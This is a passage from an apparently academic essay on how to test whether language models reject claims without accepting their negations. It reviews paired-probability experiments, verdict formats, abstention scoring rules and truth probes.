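The next test used 48 real claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of claims that fact-checking organisations have investigated. Qwen's pairs summed to 1.19 on average. The average was 1.35 for claims that the fact-checkers supported and 1.02 for claims that they refuted. The typical pair for a refuted claim was still off by 0.29, but some sums were too high and others too low, so the errors mostly cancelled out in the average.

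Some of Imel and Qi's negations also changed the tense or strength of the claim, so they built a cleaner test from 24 small invented worlds, each with exactly two possible outcomes. For example, a token is red or blue, or a switch is on or off. All three models failed this test as well, but when the prompt included an exact record of the outcome, 215 of Qwen's 288 pairs and 210 of Llama's summed to exactly one.

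Imel and Qi also paraphrased each sentence to find out how much of the discrepancy was ordinary sensitivity to wording. The discrepancy between opposites was two to ten times as large as the change from a paraphrase. Difficulty with the word "not" cannot fully explain the discrepancy, because "red" and "blue" contain no negation. Replacing "blue" with "not red" increased the discrepancy for Qwen and Llama but reduced it for Gemma.

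Random variation did not explain the failure to sum to one either. Suppose a model reports 0.2 or 0.8 with equal chance on each question. Its average answers to the two questions in a pair would sum to one, but the sums of individual pairs would differ from one by 0.3 on average. Imel and Qi drew 80 answers to each question in a subset of the worlds and found that the averages also failed to sum to one. When Llama could see the record, its average answers were off by 0.168 and its individual pairs by 0.184.

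Imel and Qi also tried a repair that averages the report for the claim with one minus the report for its opposite. Reports of 0.7 and 0.6 become (0.7 + 0.4)/2 = 0.55 for the claim and 0.45 for the opposite. For any fixed pair of reports, this cannot worsen the average Brier score across the two wordings. The result is less clear in a simulation, where the repaired figures feed into later prompts. After five rounds, the repair had lowered the average error for all three models, but only Gemma did better than with the better of the two original wordings.

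Adjusting a model's probabilities for a claim and its negation so that they sum to 1 is unsuitable for studying disbelief. Reports of 0.2 and 0.2 become 0.5 and 0.5, and so do reports of 0.8 and 0.8. A model that rejects both the claim and its negation then looks the same as one that accepts both, or one whose evidence is balanced.

These experiments, which measured how three small models revise numbers in a prompt, also provide little evidence about what the models themselves believe, since the prompts asked them to play a person with a given starting opinion.

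### Larger models and other tests

Early tests found large discrepancies in bigger models too. Freedman and Toni had GPT-4o write uncertain claims and their negations, checked them by hand and asked seven models for their confidence in each. For Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, the two confidences added up to less than 90% or more than 110% in 94% of pairs. The figure was 59% for GPT-4o, which they tested on 100 pairs, and telling it to think step by step only reduced this to 56%.

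GPT-5 came much closer to consistency in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026). The model role-played 553 people from an earlier study and estimated how likely Trump and Biden each were to win particular states in 2020. The sum of its two probabilities for a state differed from one by 0.00004 on average, compared with 0.248 for the original participants.

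But GPT-5 answered all six questions about single states before any others, and the prompt always included its seven most recent answers. When it was asked about the second candidate in a state, it could therefore see its probability for the first and subtract that from 100%. The test also used "Biden wins Ohio" as the opposite of "Trump wins Ohio", so the model never had to judge a negation.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) compares a model's answers to related forecasting questions asked in separate chats and in one shared chat. Consistency across separate chats suggests that the answers all come from one set of probabilities. In a shared chat, the model may just be keeping its later answers consistent with its earlier ones.

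Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used separate sessions for their main comparison of 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model estimated the chances that a stock's next daily return would fall inside or outside various ranges. Andrews and Sarkar then calculated how much a gambler could be sure of winning by betting against the answers, a strategy known as a Dutch book. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to a claim and 0.6 to its opposite. The gambler can sell it two tickets for a total of $1.30, one paying $1 if the claim is true and the other paying $1 if it is false. Only one ticket pays out, so the gambler keeps 30 cents. With $2 staked across the two tickets, that is 15 cents per dollar, or half the amount by which the two probabilities exceed 1.

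The guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Each calculation covered 14 events, including complementary pairs, so GPT-OSS-120B's average discrepancy on a pair was at most about 0.004. A large discrepancy is therefore not inevitable, even when the questions are asked in separate chats. The models differed far less in accuracy, with average Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216 per event.

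Small changes to the procedure still affected GPT-OSS-120B. Asking about an event and its complement together made its answers more consistent, and asking about all 14 events at once removed nearly all the inconsistency. Irrelevant remarks made its answers less consistent, sometimes increasing the inconsistency tenfold. One of the most damaging was a user's note that their gut feeling was about 70%. Randomness contributed little, since 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five runs.

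Li and colleagues show how much the result depends on how a researcher obtains the probability. They gave Qwen3.8-27B texts to which exactly one of three labels applied. For instance, a hypothesis might follow from a premise (entailment), contradict it or do neither. For each label, they asked the model whether it was true that the label applied and whether it was true that it did not, which produced 480 pairs of questions. They also tested Jev, a commercial model that answers such questions with a probability instead of text.

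| Source of the probability | Average size of discrepancy | Average with sign | "Yes" to both | "No" to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, first token | 0.293 | −0.264 | 4 pairs | 196 pairs |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated figure | 0.122 | +0.054 | 47 pairs | 10 pairs |
| Jev | 0.064 | +0.054 | 31 pairs | 1 pair |

Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 41% of pairs when measured by its first tokens, but in 2% when measured by the figures it stated. Someone who looked only at first tokens might have concluded that the model often rejects claims without accepting their negations.

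### What a discrepancy can mean

Qwen's first-token probabilities averaged 0.11 for "the label is entailment" and 0.42 for "the label is not entailment". We would expect roughly this pattern if Smart is right that one can reject a claim without accepting its negation, but less interesting explanations would also account for it.

One is a tendency to favour a particular answer. People answering surveys tend to agree with whatever statement they see. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested models for this tendency with questions in English, German and Polish, and found that they favour "no", whether it means agreeing or disagreeing. This lowers the probability of "yes" for both members of a pair. If a model would otherwise give 0.3 and 0.7, and the bias lowers each by 0.15, it gives 0.15 and 0.55, which sum to 0.7 instead of 1, a discrepancy of −0.3.

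Researchers can check for a bias towards "yes" or "no" by rewriting questions so that "no" expresses acceptance, or by asking the model to choose between two named outcomes. Li and colleagues instead used texts to which exactly one of three labels applies, so coherent probabilities must average 1/3 for "the label is X" and 2/3 for "the label is not X". Qwen's first-token averages were too low by 0.095 for the first and 0.169 for the second, which fits a general lean towards "no" plus a further difficulty with complements. The average was even further below 2/3, by 0.232, when the question named the other two labels instead ("the label is either Y or Z"), so the word "not" was not the main problem.

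Sensitivity to wording could also explain a discrepancy between a model's answers to a claim and its negation. Keeling and Street point out that a model can give different probabilities for "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" If two ways of asking the same question give answers 0.1 apart, wording alone could explain a discrepancy of 0.1 between a claim and its negation. Imel and Qi's paraphrases allow this comparison. Li and colleagues had no ordinary paraphrases, but Jev's answers to "not X" and "either Y or Z" differed by 0.060 on average, about as much as its discrepancy of 0.064. Jev's discrepancy may therefore come largely from wording. Random variation between repeated calls would produce a discrepancy of only 0.013.

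The numbers might also measure support for the claim and support against it separately, with the rest left uncommitted, as in Dempster-Shafer theory. This reading partly fits Freedman and Toni's prompt, which asks for confidence that a statement is "correct, accurate, and truthful", because a model with little evidence could reasonably have little confidence in either the claim or its negation.

But this reading does not fit Qwen's average of 1.18 in the simulation, because support for a claim and its negation can never sum to more than one. Sums above one would make sense if the model were reporting plausibility, meaning how far the evidence leaves each side open. Adding evidence should then bring the sum down towards one but not below it, yet restoring the source lowered Qwen's average to 0.89. Imel and Qi also explicitly told the model to report a probability and to use 0.5 for evenly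 balanced evidence. To test the idea properly, a researcher would have to ask for support directly, vary the amount of evidence on each side, and see whether the uncommitted part shrinks as evidence accumulates.

Even a discrepancy that remains after all these controls would not show that disbelief is a distinct attitude, because incoherent credences would explain it just as well. Andrews and Sarkar note that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may not correspond to its beliefs. If a discrepancy reflects an attitude, it should at least appear in both the first-token probabilities and the stated figures, and Qwen's large negative discrepancy does not.

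A discrepancy of zero would not count against Smart either, since someone who has a separate attitude of rejection can still have a credence of 0.03 in the claim and 0.97 in its negation. The two answers may sum to 1 even if the model has no view about the claim, because a model that answers 0.5 to every question also passes the test.

The most suggestive cases are those where Qwen is confident. In many pairs, its first-token probability for "the label is X" was near 0, while its probability for "the label is not X" was well below 1. If this pattern also appeared in the stated figures, persisted under paraphrase and did not depend on whether "no" meant agreement, the model might be rejecting the claim without accepting its negation. It might also be answering "no" to any claim it lacks grounds to assert, like the pollster who would not predict that X or Y would win. Two low probabilities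 fit both explanations, so distinguishing them requires letting the model answer "false" and "I can't tell" separately.

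## Asking a model for a verdict and reading its "no"

A verdict question asks a model to choose a position on a claim rather than give a number. If the only choices are "true" and "false", a model without grounds for "true" has to answer "false", so a better question has five options.

| Option | What it keeps from counting as disbelief |
|---|---|
| True | Acceptance that comes out as a "no" after a negative question ("It isn't open, is it?" "No, it is") |
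| False | Nothing, since this is the answer that should express disbelief |
| Open: there is evidence, but it does not settle the matter, even if one answer is likelier | Suspension, including suspension that leans towards "no" |
| No information | The lack of any attitude, as with an invented city |
| Faulty: the claim is unclear or assumes something that is not so | Objections to the wording or to an assumption |

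Without the words "even if one answer is likelier", the detective who leans towards the butler's innocence but has not ruled him out may well choose "false" because "open" sounds too neutral. The same goes for someone with a ticket in a large lottery. If a model declines to choose any option, the researcher should record a refusal.

Many tests combine some of these options. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with no correct choice. In one version of the instructions, they told the model to answer ABSTAIN if it was unsure, and in another, if none of the choices was correct. A model that rejects every choice would therefore give the same answer as a model that cannot decide between them. *CLEAR* (2026), a study of 17 models on medical questions, tested "None of the Above", "I don't know" and "I need assistance" as separate labels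 and treated only "None of the Above" as a rejection.

Cochinescu (2026), in *Truth for Believable AI*, argues that a model should decline to answer when it does not know, hedge when it is unsure, and admit the error and revise when it was wrong. A single confidence threshold cannot distinguish these cases. But Cochinescu's own system gives the same label, not knowing, to a model that has no candidate answer and to one that has a candidate but less than 0.15 confidence in it.

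Adding options also changes the answers. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) tested 11 models on questions whose correct answers had been removed from the choices. Adding a "none" option made every model less likely to pick a wrong answer to these questions, but it also made ten of them decline more questions whose correct answer was listed. Ling and colleagues similarly found that adding "Unknown" to true-or-false questions inflated how often models abstained. Prompted models can also overuse the label "false". A researcher can measure these tendencies by including claims whose correct label is clear, such as Sydney being the capital of Australia ("false") and the invented city of Veldrasund being in Norway ("no information"). If a model calls most claims about invented cities false, its other "false" verdicts are weak evidence of disbelief.

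### What a "no" can express

In ordinary conversation, users don't give the model five options to choose from. If a user writes, "I read in a council notice that the Tarn Bridge has reopened. Is that right?" and the model answers "No," the answer could mean at least five things.

| What the "no" expresses | Spelled out | Follow-up question | Reply that points to this meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the negation | "The bridge is still closed." | Is the bridge still closed? | "Yes" |
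| Weak rejection | "Not as far as I know." | Do you have evidence that it is closed, or just no report that it has reopened? | "Just no report" |
| Correction of a false assumption | "It never closed." | Had the bridge been closed? | "No" |
| Refusal | "No, I can't give traffic information." | Are you declining to answer, or saying that the bridge has not reopened? | "Declining" |
| Correction of the user | "The notice was about the footpath." | Has the bridge reopened? (in a new chat that does not mention the notice) | Anything except "no" |

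It makes sense to check for a refusal first, because the other questions assume the model has given a verdict. Suppose the model says it is answering the question. The researcher then opens a new chat, leaves out the notice and asks whether the bridge has reopened. The model says "no" again, so it was not merely correcting what the user said about the notice. The researcher also asks whether the bridge had been closed. The model says repairs began in March, so it accepts the assumption behind the word "reopened".

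Next, the researcher asks what the "no" is based on. If the model says only that it has seen no report of a reopening, and answers "I can't tell" when asked whether the bridge is still closed, its "no" was a weak rejection, like that of the pollster who declined to predict a win for either X or Y. If it says that the repairs will last until next summer and that the bridge is still closed, it believes the negation.

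A model with Smart's distinct attitude of rejection would instead cite evidence against the reopening, say the question was settled, and still not accept that the bridge was closed. One such set of answers could easily be a slip, so the researcher would have to find the same pattern under several wordings.

Checking the assumption that the bridge closed also prevents a mistake with paired questions. If the bridge never closed, a well-informed model will answer "no" to both "Has it reopened?" and "Is it still closed?" These answers are consistent, because the two claims are opposites only if the bridge had closed, but together they look like a rejection of a claim and its negation.

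The researcher should ask most of these questions in separate chats, as with paired probabilities. The question about refusing has to come in the original chat because it concerns the model's reply there.

### Answering a different question

Follow-up questions help only if the model answers the question the researcher asked. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur et al., 2024) introduced KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 questions in 13 tasks about facts, beliefs and knowledge. The possible answers are "Yes", "No" and "Undeterminable". In one task, the user says "I believe that X" and asks "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is "Yes", whether or not X is true.

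The version of the study later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* tested 24 models. Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify* reports that the most recent ones were over 90% accurate at telling true claims from false ones, but had trouble with sentences that began "I believe that". They were less likely to acknowledge that a user held a belief if the belief was false.

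KaBLE is a poor test of disbelief because its answer key accepts both "No" and "Undeterminable" for false claims, so it doesn't separate disbelief from suspended judgment. Suzgun and colleagues also report that GPT-4o answered "No" to a true claim about Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize, which he won after the model's knowledge cutoff. A "no information" option would have given the model a better answer to choose.

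*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) investigated why models get the question about the user's belief wrong. It tested ten open models on 500 true and 500 false claims, replacing "believe" with 17 other expressions such as "suppose", "am certain" and "vaguely remember". Accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for false claims than for true ones with "believe", and 50 points lower with "vaguely remember".

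The models' written reasoning suggests an explanation. In one case, a user supposed that Pope Urban III had called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. In its reasoning, Gemma 3 12B treated the question as whether this was true, pointed out that the pope was Urban II and that the Holy Land was under Muslim rule, and answered "No". The question was actually whether the user supposed it, so the answer was wrong, but it is quite good evidence that the model rejects the claim.

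About 43% of the reasoning texts that Nguyen and Salim sampled checked the facts in this way. When the claim was false, these texts led to the right answer 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. This correlation doesn't prove that fact-checking causes the errors, because some prompts might encourage both. Nguyen and Salim therefore added a sentence telling the models to answer the question about the user's stated belief, not to check facts. Averaged over "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain", accuracy on false claims rose from 48.3% to 80.7%. An instruction to check the facts lowered it to 37.2%. The abstract of an earlier version, *Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?*, which covers nine models, reports a rise from 51% to 88% with the instruction not to fact-check.

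The results for "I seriously doubt that X" are the most relevant to disbelief. When asked "Do I seriously doubt that X?", the models answered correctly 69% of the time when X was false but only 54% when X was true. They were apparently less reliable at confirming doubts that they classified as mistaken. The instruction not to fact-check raised these figures to 81% and 78%.

Nguyen and Salim also reduced the attention that the models paid to the claim while writing the answer. This raised accuracy on false claims from 59% to 71% in Llama 3.1 8B, and the model remained nearly as good at judging whether the claims were true. The other nine models improved little or got worse, so attention to the claim is at most part of the explanation.

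The size of the problem varies a lot between models. Without any special instruction, Llama 3.3 70B acknowledged at least 93% of false beliefs, while Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B acknowledged about a third. The study included no closed frontier models. Adding a single sentence to the prompt removed most of the errors, so a researcher who wants a model's own verdict should specify that the question is whether the claim is true, not whether the user believes it or ought to.

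### Question form and option order

A lean towards one answer, which can distort paired probabilities, also affects verdicts. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models about simple inferences with words like "probably" and "might", mostly with step-by-step reasoning switched off. For example, if Savir must be at the party, is he probably there? They calculated each model's accuracy separately for questions whose right answer was "yes" and those whose right answer was "no", and used the lower figure as its score. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores 0.5. Only nine models scored above 0.5.

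How informative a "no" is depends on the model. On questions without a negation, Gemma 4 31B rejected 98% of the invalid inferences and at most 2.3% of the valid ones, so it was more than 40 times as likely to say "no" when that was the right answer as when it was the wrong one. The small Gemma 4 E2B rejected 99% of the invalid inferences but also about half of the valid ones, so it was less than twice as likely to say "no" when that was right as when it was wrong.

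The wording of a negated question can reverse the meaning of a model's answer. Hasan and colleagues compared "Is it incorrect that...?" and "Is it invalid to conclude that...?" with the same questions using "not correct" and "not valid". Average accuracy was 52.3% with "incorrect" and "invalid" but 33.6% with "not". With "not", Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, and its share of "yes" answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5%.

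These scores are weaker evidence of bad logic than they appear. In English, "Is it not correct that he is probably there?" is often a request for agreement, and someone who thinks he is probably there would naturally answer "yes". Hasan and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity but count "no" as the right answer. The result is a good reason to avoid such questions when looking for disbelief. "Is the bridge still closed?" is safer than "Is it not correct that the bridge has reopened?", where "no" could mean that the bridge has reopened or that it hasn't.

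The order of the options matters for some models too. Nguyen and Salim moved "Yes" from first to second place in their question about the user's belief. Accuracy on false claims fell from 79% to 60% for Gemma 3 4B, but rose from 25% to 36% for Llama 3.2 3B. Most of the other models changed by only a few points, and all ten did worse on false claims than on true ones in both orders. Rotating the options and averaging the results deals with the order effect and takes little extra work.

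### When abstaining pays

Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a guess never scores worse than abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examines ten popular benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for admitting ignorance, while the tenth gives partial credit. The paper proposes choosing a threshold t and stating the scoring rule in the prompt: a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

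Suppose a model has confidence c in its best answer. It gains 1 point with probability c and loses t/(1 − t) with probability 1 − c, so its expected score is

**c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)**

The denominator is positive for any t below 1, so the expected score is positive exactly when c is greater than t. Abstaining scores 0, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. If a model is 80% confident, its expected score for answering is 0.2 points at t = 0.75 and -1 point at t = 0.9.

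This offers another way to measure a credence, but only if the model follows the rule. If it answers "false" at t = 0.75 and abstains at t = 0.9, its confidence that the claim is false should lie between 0.75 and 0.9.

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested whether open models abstain when their confidence is below a stated threshold, t. The main experiments used short-answer general-knowledge questions and 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from different stages of training. The prompts used a later wording by Kalai and colleagues, in which abstaining earns t points, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. If an answer has probability c of being right, giving it earns c points on average, so the break-even point is still c = t.

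At a threshold of t = 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of the questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only their answer or "I abstain", abstention rose to 91%. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models more cautious, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. Eight other models, with up to 32 billion parameters, also barely reacted to the threshold when they had the line.

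Some decisions were inconsistent with any fixed confidence. A model that follows the rule should never abstain on a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one. Without the extra line, the 12 models did this on 13.5% of questions on average, and one model did it on 40%.

To test whether the models had failed only because they didn't know how confident they were, Moon showed them one of their own answers and stated the probability that it was correct. For probabilities between 60% and 85%, a model that follows the rule should give the answer at t = 0.5 and withhold it at t = 0.9. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule perfectly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. Some models relied partly on their own estimates instead of the stated probability, so the test does not fully separate failing to apply the rule from misjudging confidence.

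Training one of the models, OLMo 3 7B, to follow stated thresholds had mixed results. The trained model answered 17% of questions at t = 0.3, which was not included in its training, and 31% at the stricter t = 0.5, which was. At t = 0.75 it answered only 1%, but more than 93% when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words."

Larger models respond to thresholds more, but still imperfectly. Moon reports that in a later study by Kalai and colleagues, four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% all four would have scored better by always abstaining. GPT-4o has also abstained too often, declining to answer 47% of questions when told to use a threshold of only 10%.

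### Why abstaining is not suspending judgment

Abstaining would not show that a model had suspended judgment, even if the model followed the scoring rule perfectly. Suppose it has a credence of 0.2 in the claim that the butler is guilty, so it is 80% confident in the answer "false". It should answer "false" at t = 0.75 and abstain at t = 0.9. Its evidence and credence are the same in both cases, and only the penalty for a mistake has changed.

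Under this rule, people can abstain on claims they disbelieve and answer "false" to claims on which they suspend judgment. A person who is 95% confident that a rumour is false may reject it and still abstain at t = 0.99, because the expected loss from answering is 4 points. Someone with one ticket in a fair lottery of 1,000 is 99.9% confident that "My ticket will win" is false, so she should answer "false" at the same threshold, but she may regard the matter as open until the draw. Someone who has never come across a claim will also usually abstain.

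*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) models abstention as a decision in which a language model compares its confidence with an implicit threshold. On that account, a change in either the confidence or the threshold can produce an abstention.

Moon's results make it still harder to read abstentions as suspended judgment. With no scoring rule, adding the "I abstain" line raised abstention from 4% to 54%. On some questions, the models may already have suspended judgment, and the line let them say so. But at t = 0.5, the line made the final version of OLMo 3 abstain on 483 of 500 questions, and when it had to answer, it was right on 32% of those 483. It is hard to believe that it had examined nearly every question and found the evidence inconclusive. Moon also estimated each model's chance of being right from its own judgments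 of its answers, corrected against the known results. If the models had answered whenever that estimate exceeded 0.5, they would have answered 46% of the questions on average, with 71% accuracy.

Testing whether a model suspends judgment therefore requires asking it about the state of the evidence, without scoring its answer, and offering "open" and "no information" as separate options. A scoring rule is better for testing whether a model abstains when it should. Moon recommends reporting how often a model abstains, whether its decisions change with the threshold, and which questions it answers.

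### A denial as a sign of belief

Taking a sincere "no" as a sign of disbelief assumes that speakers say what they believe. They might instead say what their evidence supports. What speakers believe usually matches what their evidence supports, but the two can differ. In their study of Moore's paradox, the puzzle about asserting something and adding that one doesn't believe it, Zheng and colleagues included cases where they do.

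Zheng and colleagues asked 12 models how likely a speaker called Robin was to say various things in 12 situations. They compared the answers with two norms: a belief norm, by which people should assert only what they believe, and an evidence norm, by which they should assert only what their evidence justifies. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that a skywalk is safe, but fear makes her believe that it isn't. She may say "The skywalk is not safe" under the belief norm, and "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe that" under the evidence norm. The Qwen and Gemma models and Claude Haiku 5.5 agreed best with the belief norm. The K2 models agreed with the two norms about equally when they reasoned step by step.

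If a model followed the belief norm in its own speech, its "no" would be a sign of disbelief even when its evidence supported a "yes". But the study was about what Robin would say, and a model can describe a norm for other speakers without following it.

The skywalk case also shows the mismatch between what the models expect a speaker to say and how they interpret what she says. Most of the models that followed the belief norm judged that Robin would not say the paradoxical sentence in that case, but when given the sentence, they accepted the case as a possible explanation. With step-by-step reasoning, each family of models accepted between 27% and 58% of the situations that its own account of how Robin talks should have ruled out.

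The models' written reasoning suggests that they were applying a remembered rule. When they saw a paradoxical sentence without context, they rejected it in 70% of the reasoning texts by naming Moore's paradox or stating that sincere assertion implies belief. Such texts may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but they are consistent with the mismatch in the ratings.

This limits what a researcher can learn by following a "no" with "Do you really believe that it is false?" A model that has learned that sincere assertion implies belief may answer "yes" whatever lies behind its denial. The researcher can learn more by giving the model a task in which the claim matters. For example, after the model has denied that the Tarn Bridge has reopened, the researcher can ask it in a new chat for the quickest driving route to a hospital on the other bank. A model that disbelieves the claim should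 give a route that avoids the bridge, while one that had merely seen no report of a reopening should suggest checking first whether the bridge is open.

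## Looking for disbelief in a model's internal states

A model's written answers depend on the wording of the question, the options offered and the scoring rule, so some researchers look instead at the model's internal states as it processes a claim. If they found a state that accompanied rejecting a claim, and that differed from the states that accompany accepting its negation and having no information, it would be evidence of disbelief that did not depend on the model answering "no".

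### How a truth probe works

A language model converts each token of its input into a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates that list in each layer. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers and 4,096 activations per token in each layer. A truth probe receives only the activations, not the text. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) compares this to working out from a brain scan whether a person believes the claim they are thinking about.

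To train a probe, researchers take statements they already know to be true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France". They run each statement through the model and record the activations in one layer, usually at the final full stop. The simplest method subtracts the average activations of the false statements from the average for the true ones. The difference is a direction, and the probe scores a new statement by how far its activations lie along that direction.

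Suppose the model's activations for each statement were just two numbers. True statements average (4, 1) and false ones average (2, 3), so the direction from false to true is (2, −2) and the halfway point is (3, 2). To score a statement, the probe subtracts the halfway point from its activations, multiplies the results by 2 and −2, and adds them up. The average true statement scores 4 and the average false one scores −4. Suppose a statement about an invented city has activations of (10, 5), far from both groups. Its score is 2 × 7 − 2 × 3 = 8, so the probe classifies it as true, with higher confidence than for the average true statement.

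### One axis for true and false

Early probes placed every statement somewhere on a single scale from false to true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, built this into the training itself, because they wanted a probe that needed no labels. They wrote out each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and trained the probe to give the two versions probabilities that minimised

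**(P(yes) − (1 − P(no)))² + (the smaller of P(yes) and P(no))²**

The first term is 0 only if the probabilities sum to one. The second term keeps the probe from meeting that condition by assigning 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.2 and 0.2 give 0.40. Training therefore steers the probe away from readings that look like suspended judgment, and more strongly from readings on which the model rejects both answers. A researcher who asks a model about a claim and its negation can measure the complement discrepancy, but this probe is trained to remove it.

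The method seemed to make it possible to find out what a model held true even when its output was false. Its accuracy averaged 71.2% over five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. When Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the method's accuracy did not fall.

Herrmann and Levinstein recount their earlier finding that one widely cited probe's accuracy dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the test included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained failures of this kind by identifying two directions in a model's internal states. One separates true from false statements whether or not they are negated. Along the other, the polarity direction, true and false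 statements switch sides when they are negated.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) then traced both directions through all the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on plain statements about cities ranked negated ones almost exactly backwards, with false statements above true ones. From the middle layers onwards, it ranked them well. The two-dimensional picture came from layer 12, where the two directions are about equally important, so it probably shows a stage in the model's processing rather than how the model finally represents a statement's truth.

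The backwards layers could badly mislead someone looking for disbelief. A probe there classifies both "Paris is in Australia" and "Paris is not in Australia" as false, so the model would seem to reject a claim without accepting its negation, as Smart's view allows. But the pattern disappears a few layers later.

Probes pick up more than surface wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested this by predicting truth from the words alone, which worked little better than chance on most of the usual datasets. It also reports that probes trained on statements about which number is larger or smaller scored 0.97 on statements about Spanish vocabulary, where wording alone scored 0.49. But a probe trained only on "larger than" statements in a 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.07 on "smaller than" statements, getting nearly all of them backwards.

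### Three classes instead of two

In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad train probes to sort statements into true, false and neither, instead of placing them on a single scale. They tested 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Seven had only general pre-training, and nine had further training for chat or following instructions.

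Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's three datasets cover the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words, with between 6,903 and 8,500 statements each. Each dataset includes statements that are true, false or neither, in both affirmative and negated forms. "The city of Mâcon is located in France" is true, and "Zolpidem is indicated for the treatment of angina" is false. "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" is neither, because both places are invented. To invent names, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad broke real ones into short runs of letters and recombined them according to how often one run follows another. They then checked the results against databases and Google searches, which left 219 of 500 invented city names.

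Most earlier probes read only the last token. This one reads all of them, because the signal for whether "The city of Riga is in Latvia" is true may appear at "Latvia" and fade by the full stop. Each of its three classifiers separates one kind of statement ("true", "false" or "neither") from the other two, and a final step turns their scores into three probabilities. The method also uses conformal prediction, which gives a set of labels that contains the correct one at a guaranteed rate. A set with two or three labels means the prediction is uncertain.

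For comparison, the study gave three older true-or-false probes the same kind of label sets and counted a statement as neither whenever the set did not contain exactly one label. Even so, these probes often confidently classified statements about invented things as true or false, as happened with the statement at (10, 5) in the example above. When asked directly with a multiple-choice question, the models instead overused a single label, which was "false" for Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct. The three-class probes did substantially better, and the one that reads every token transferred best to subjects outside its training.

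Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also conclude that models do not encode truth and falsehood as simple opposites. If they did, the "true" and "false" classifiers should have found opposite directions along one line, and a measure called effective rank would be close to 1. The average was 1.93, close to the value of 2 given by two equally important, independent directions.

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the design itself tilts the two directions away from being opposites. Suppose true statements lie at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and neither statements at (0, 2), with equal numbers of each. Truth and falsehood are then exact opposites. But the "true" classifier has to separate true statements from both false and neither statements, so its direction also points away from the neither statements. If we subtract averages as before, the "true" direction is (1.5, −1) and the "false"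 direction is (−1.5, −1). The angle between them is about 113 degrees instead of 180. The study's classifiers use a different calculation, but they also have to separate each class from the other two. Its results support the view that neither statements occupy a region of their own, but they do not show that a model represents falsehood as anything other than the opposite of truth.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also tested whether the directions affect what the models write. They stopped a statement just before its last part, as in "The city of Riga is in", and shifted the activations along the "true" direction or against it. They then compared the change in the probability of the correct ending with the change for a random ending of the same length, because a shift that made every ending more likely would not be evidence about truth. At the strongest setting, the extra effect on the correct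 ending was 0.439 standard deviations of the unexplained variation, compared with 0.155 for the simple difference of averages. A probe based on the truth and polarity directions reached 0.411, although it classified statements less well.

So the "true" direction has some influence on the output. The experiment did not test the "false" or "neither" directions, so the evidence is weakest for disbelief, the state that matters most here. Shifting a model towards "false" might make it deny a claim it would otherwise accept, or might only make the correct word less likely.

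### Invented names and familiar fictions

Every neither statement in these datasets contains invented names, so a probe could pick them out by detecting that the model does not recognise a name. Models do carry such a signal. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many separate features, and found a feature that responds to unfamiliar players, films, songs and cities. It was active for the misspelt "Michael Joordan" but not for "Michael Jordan".

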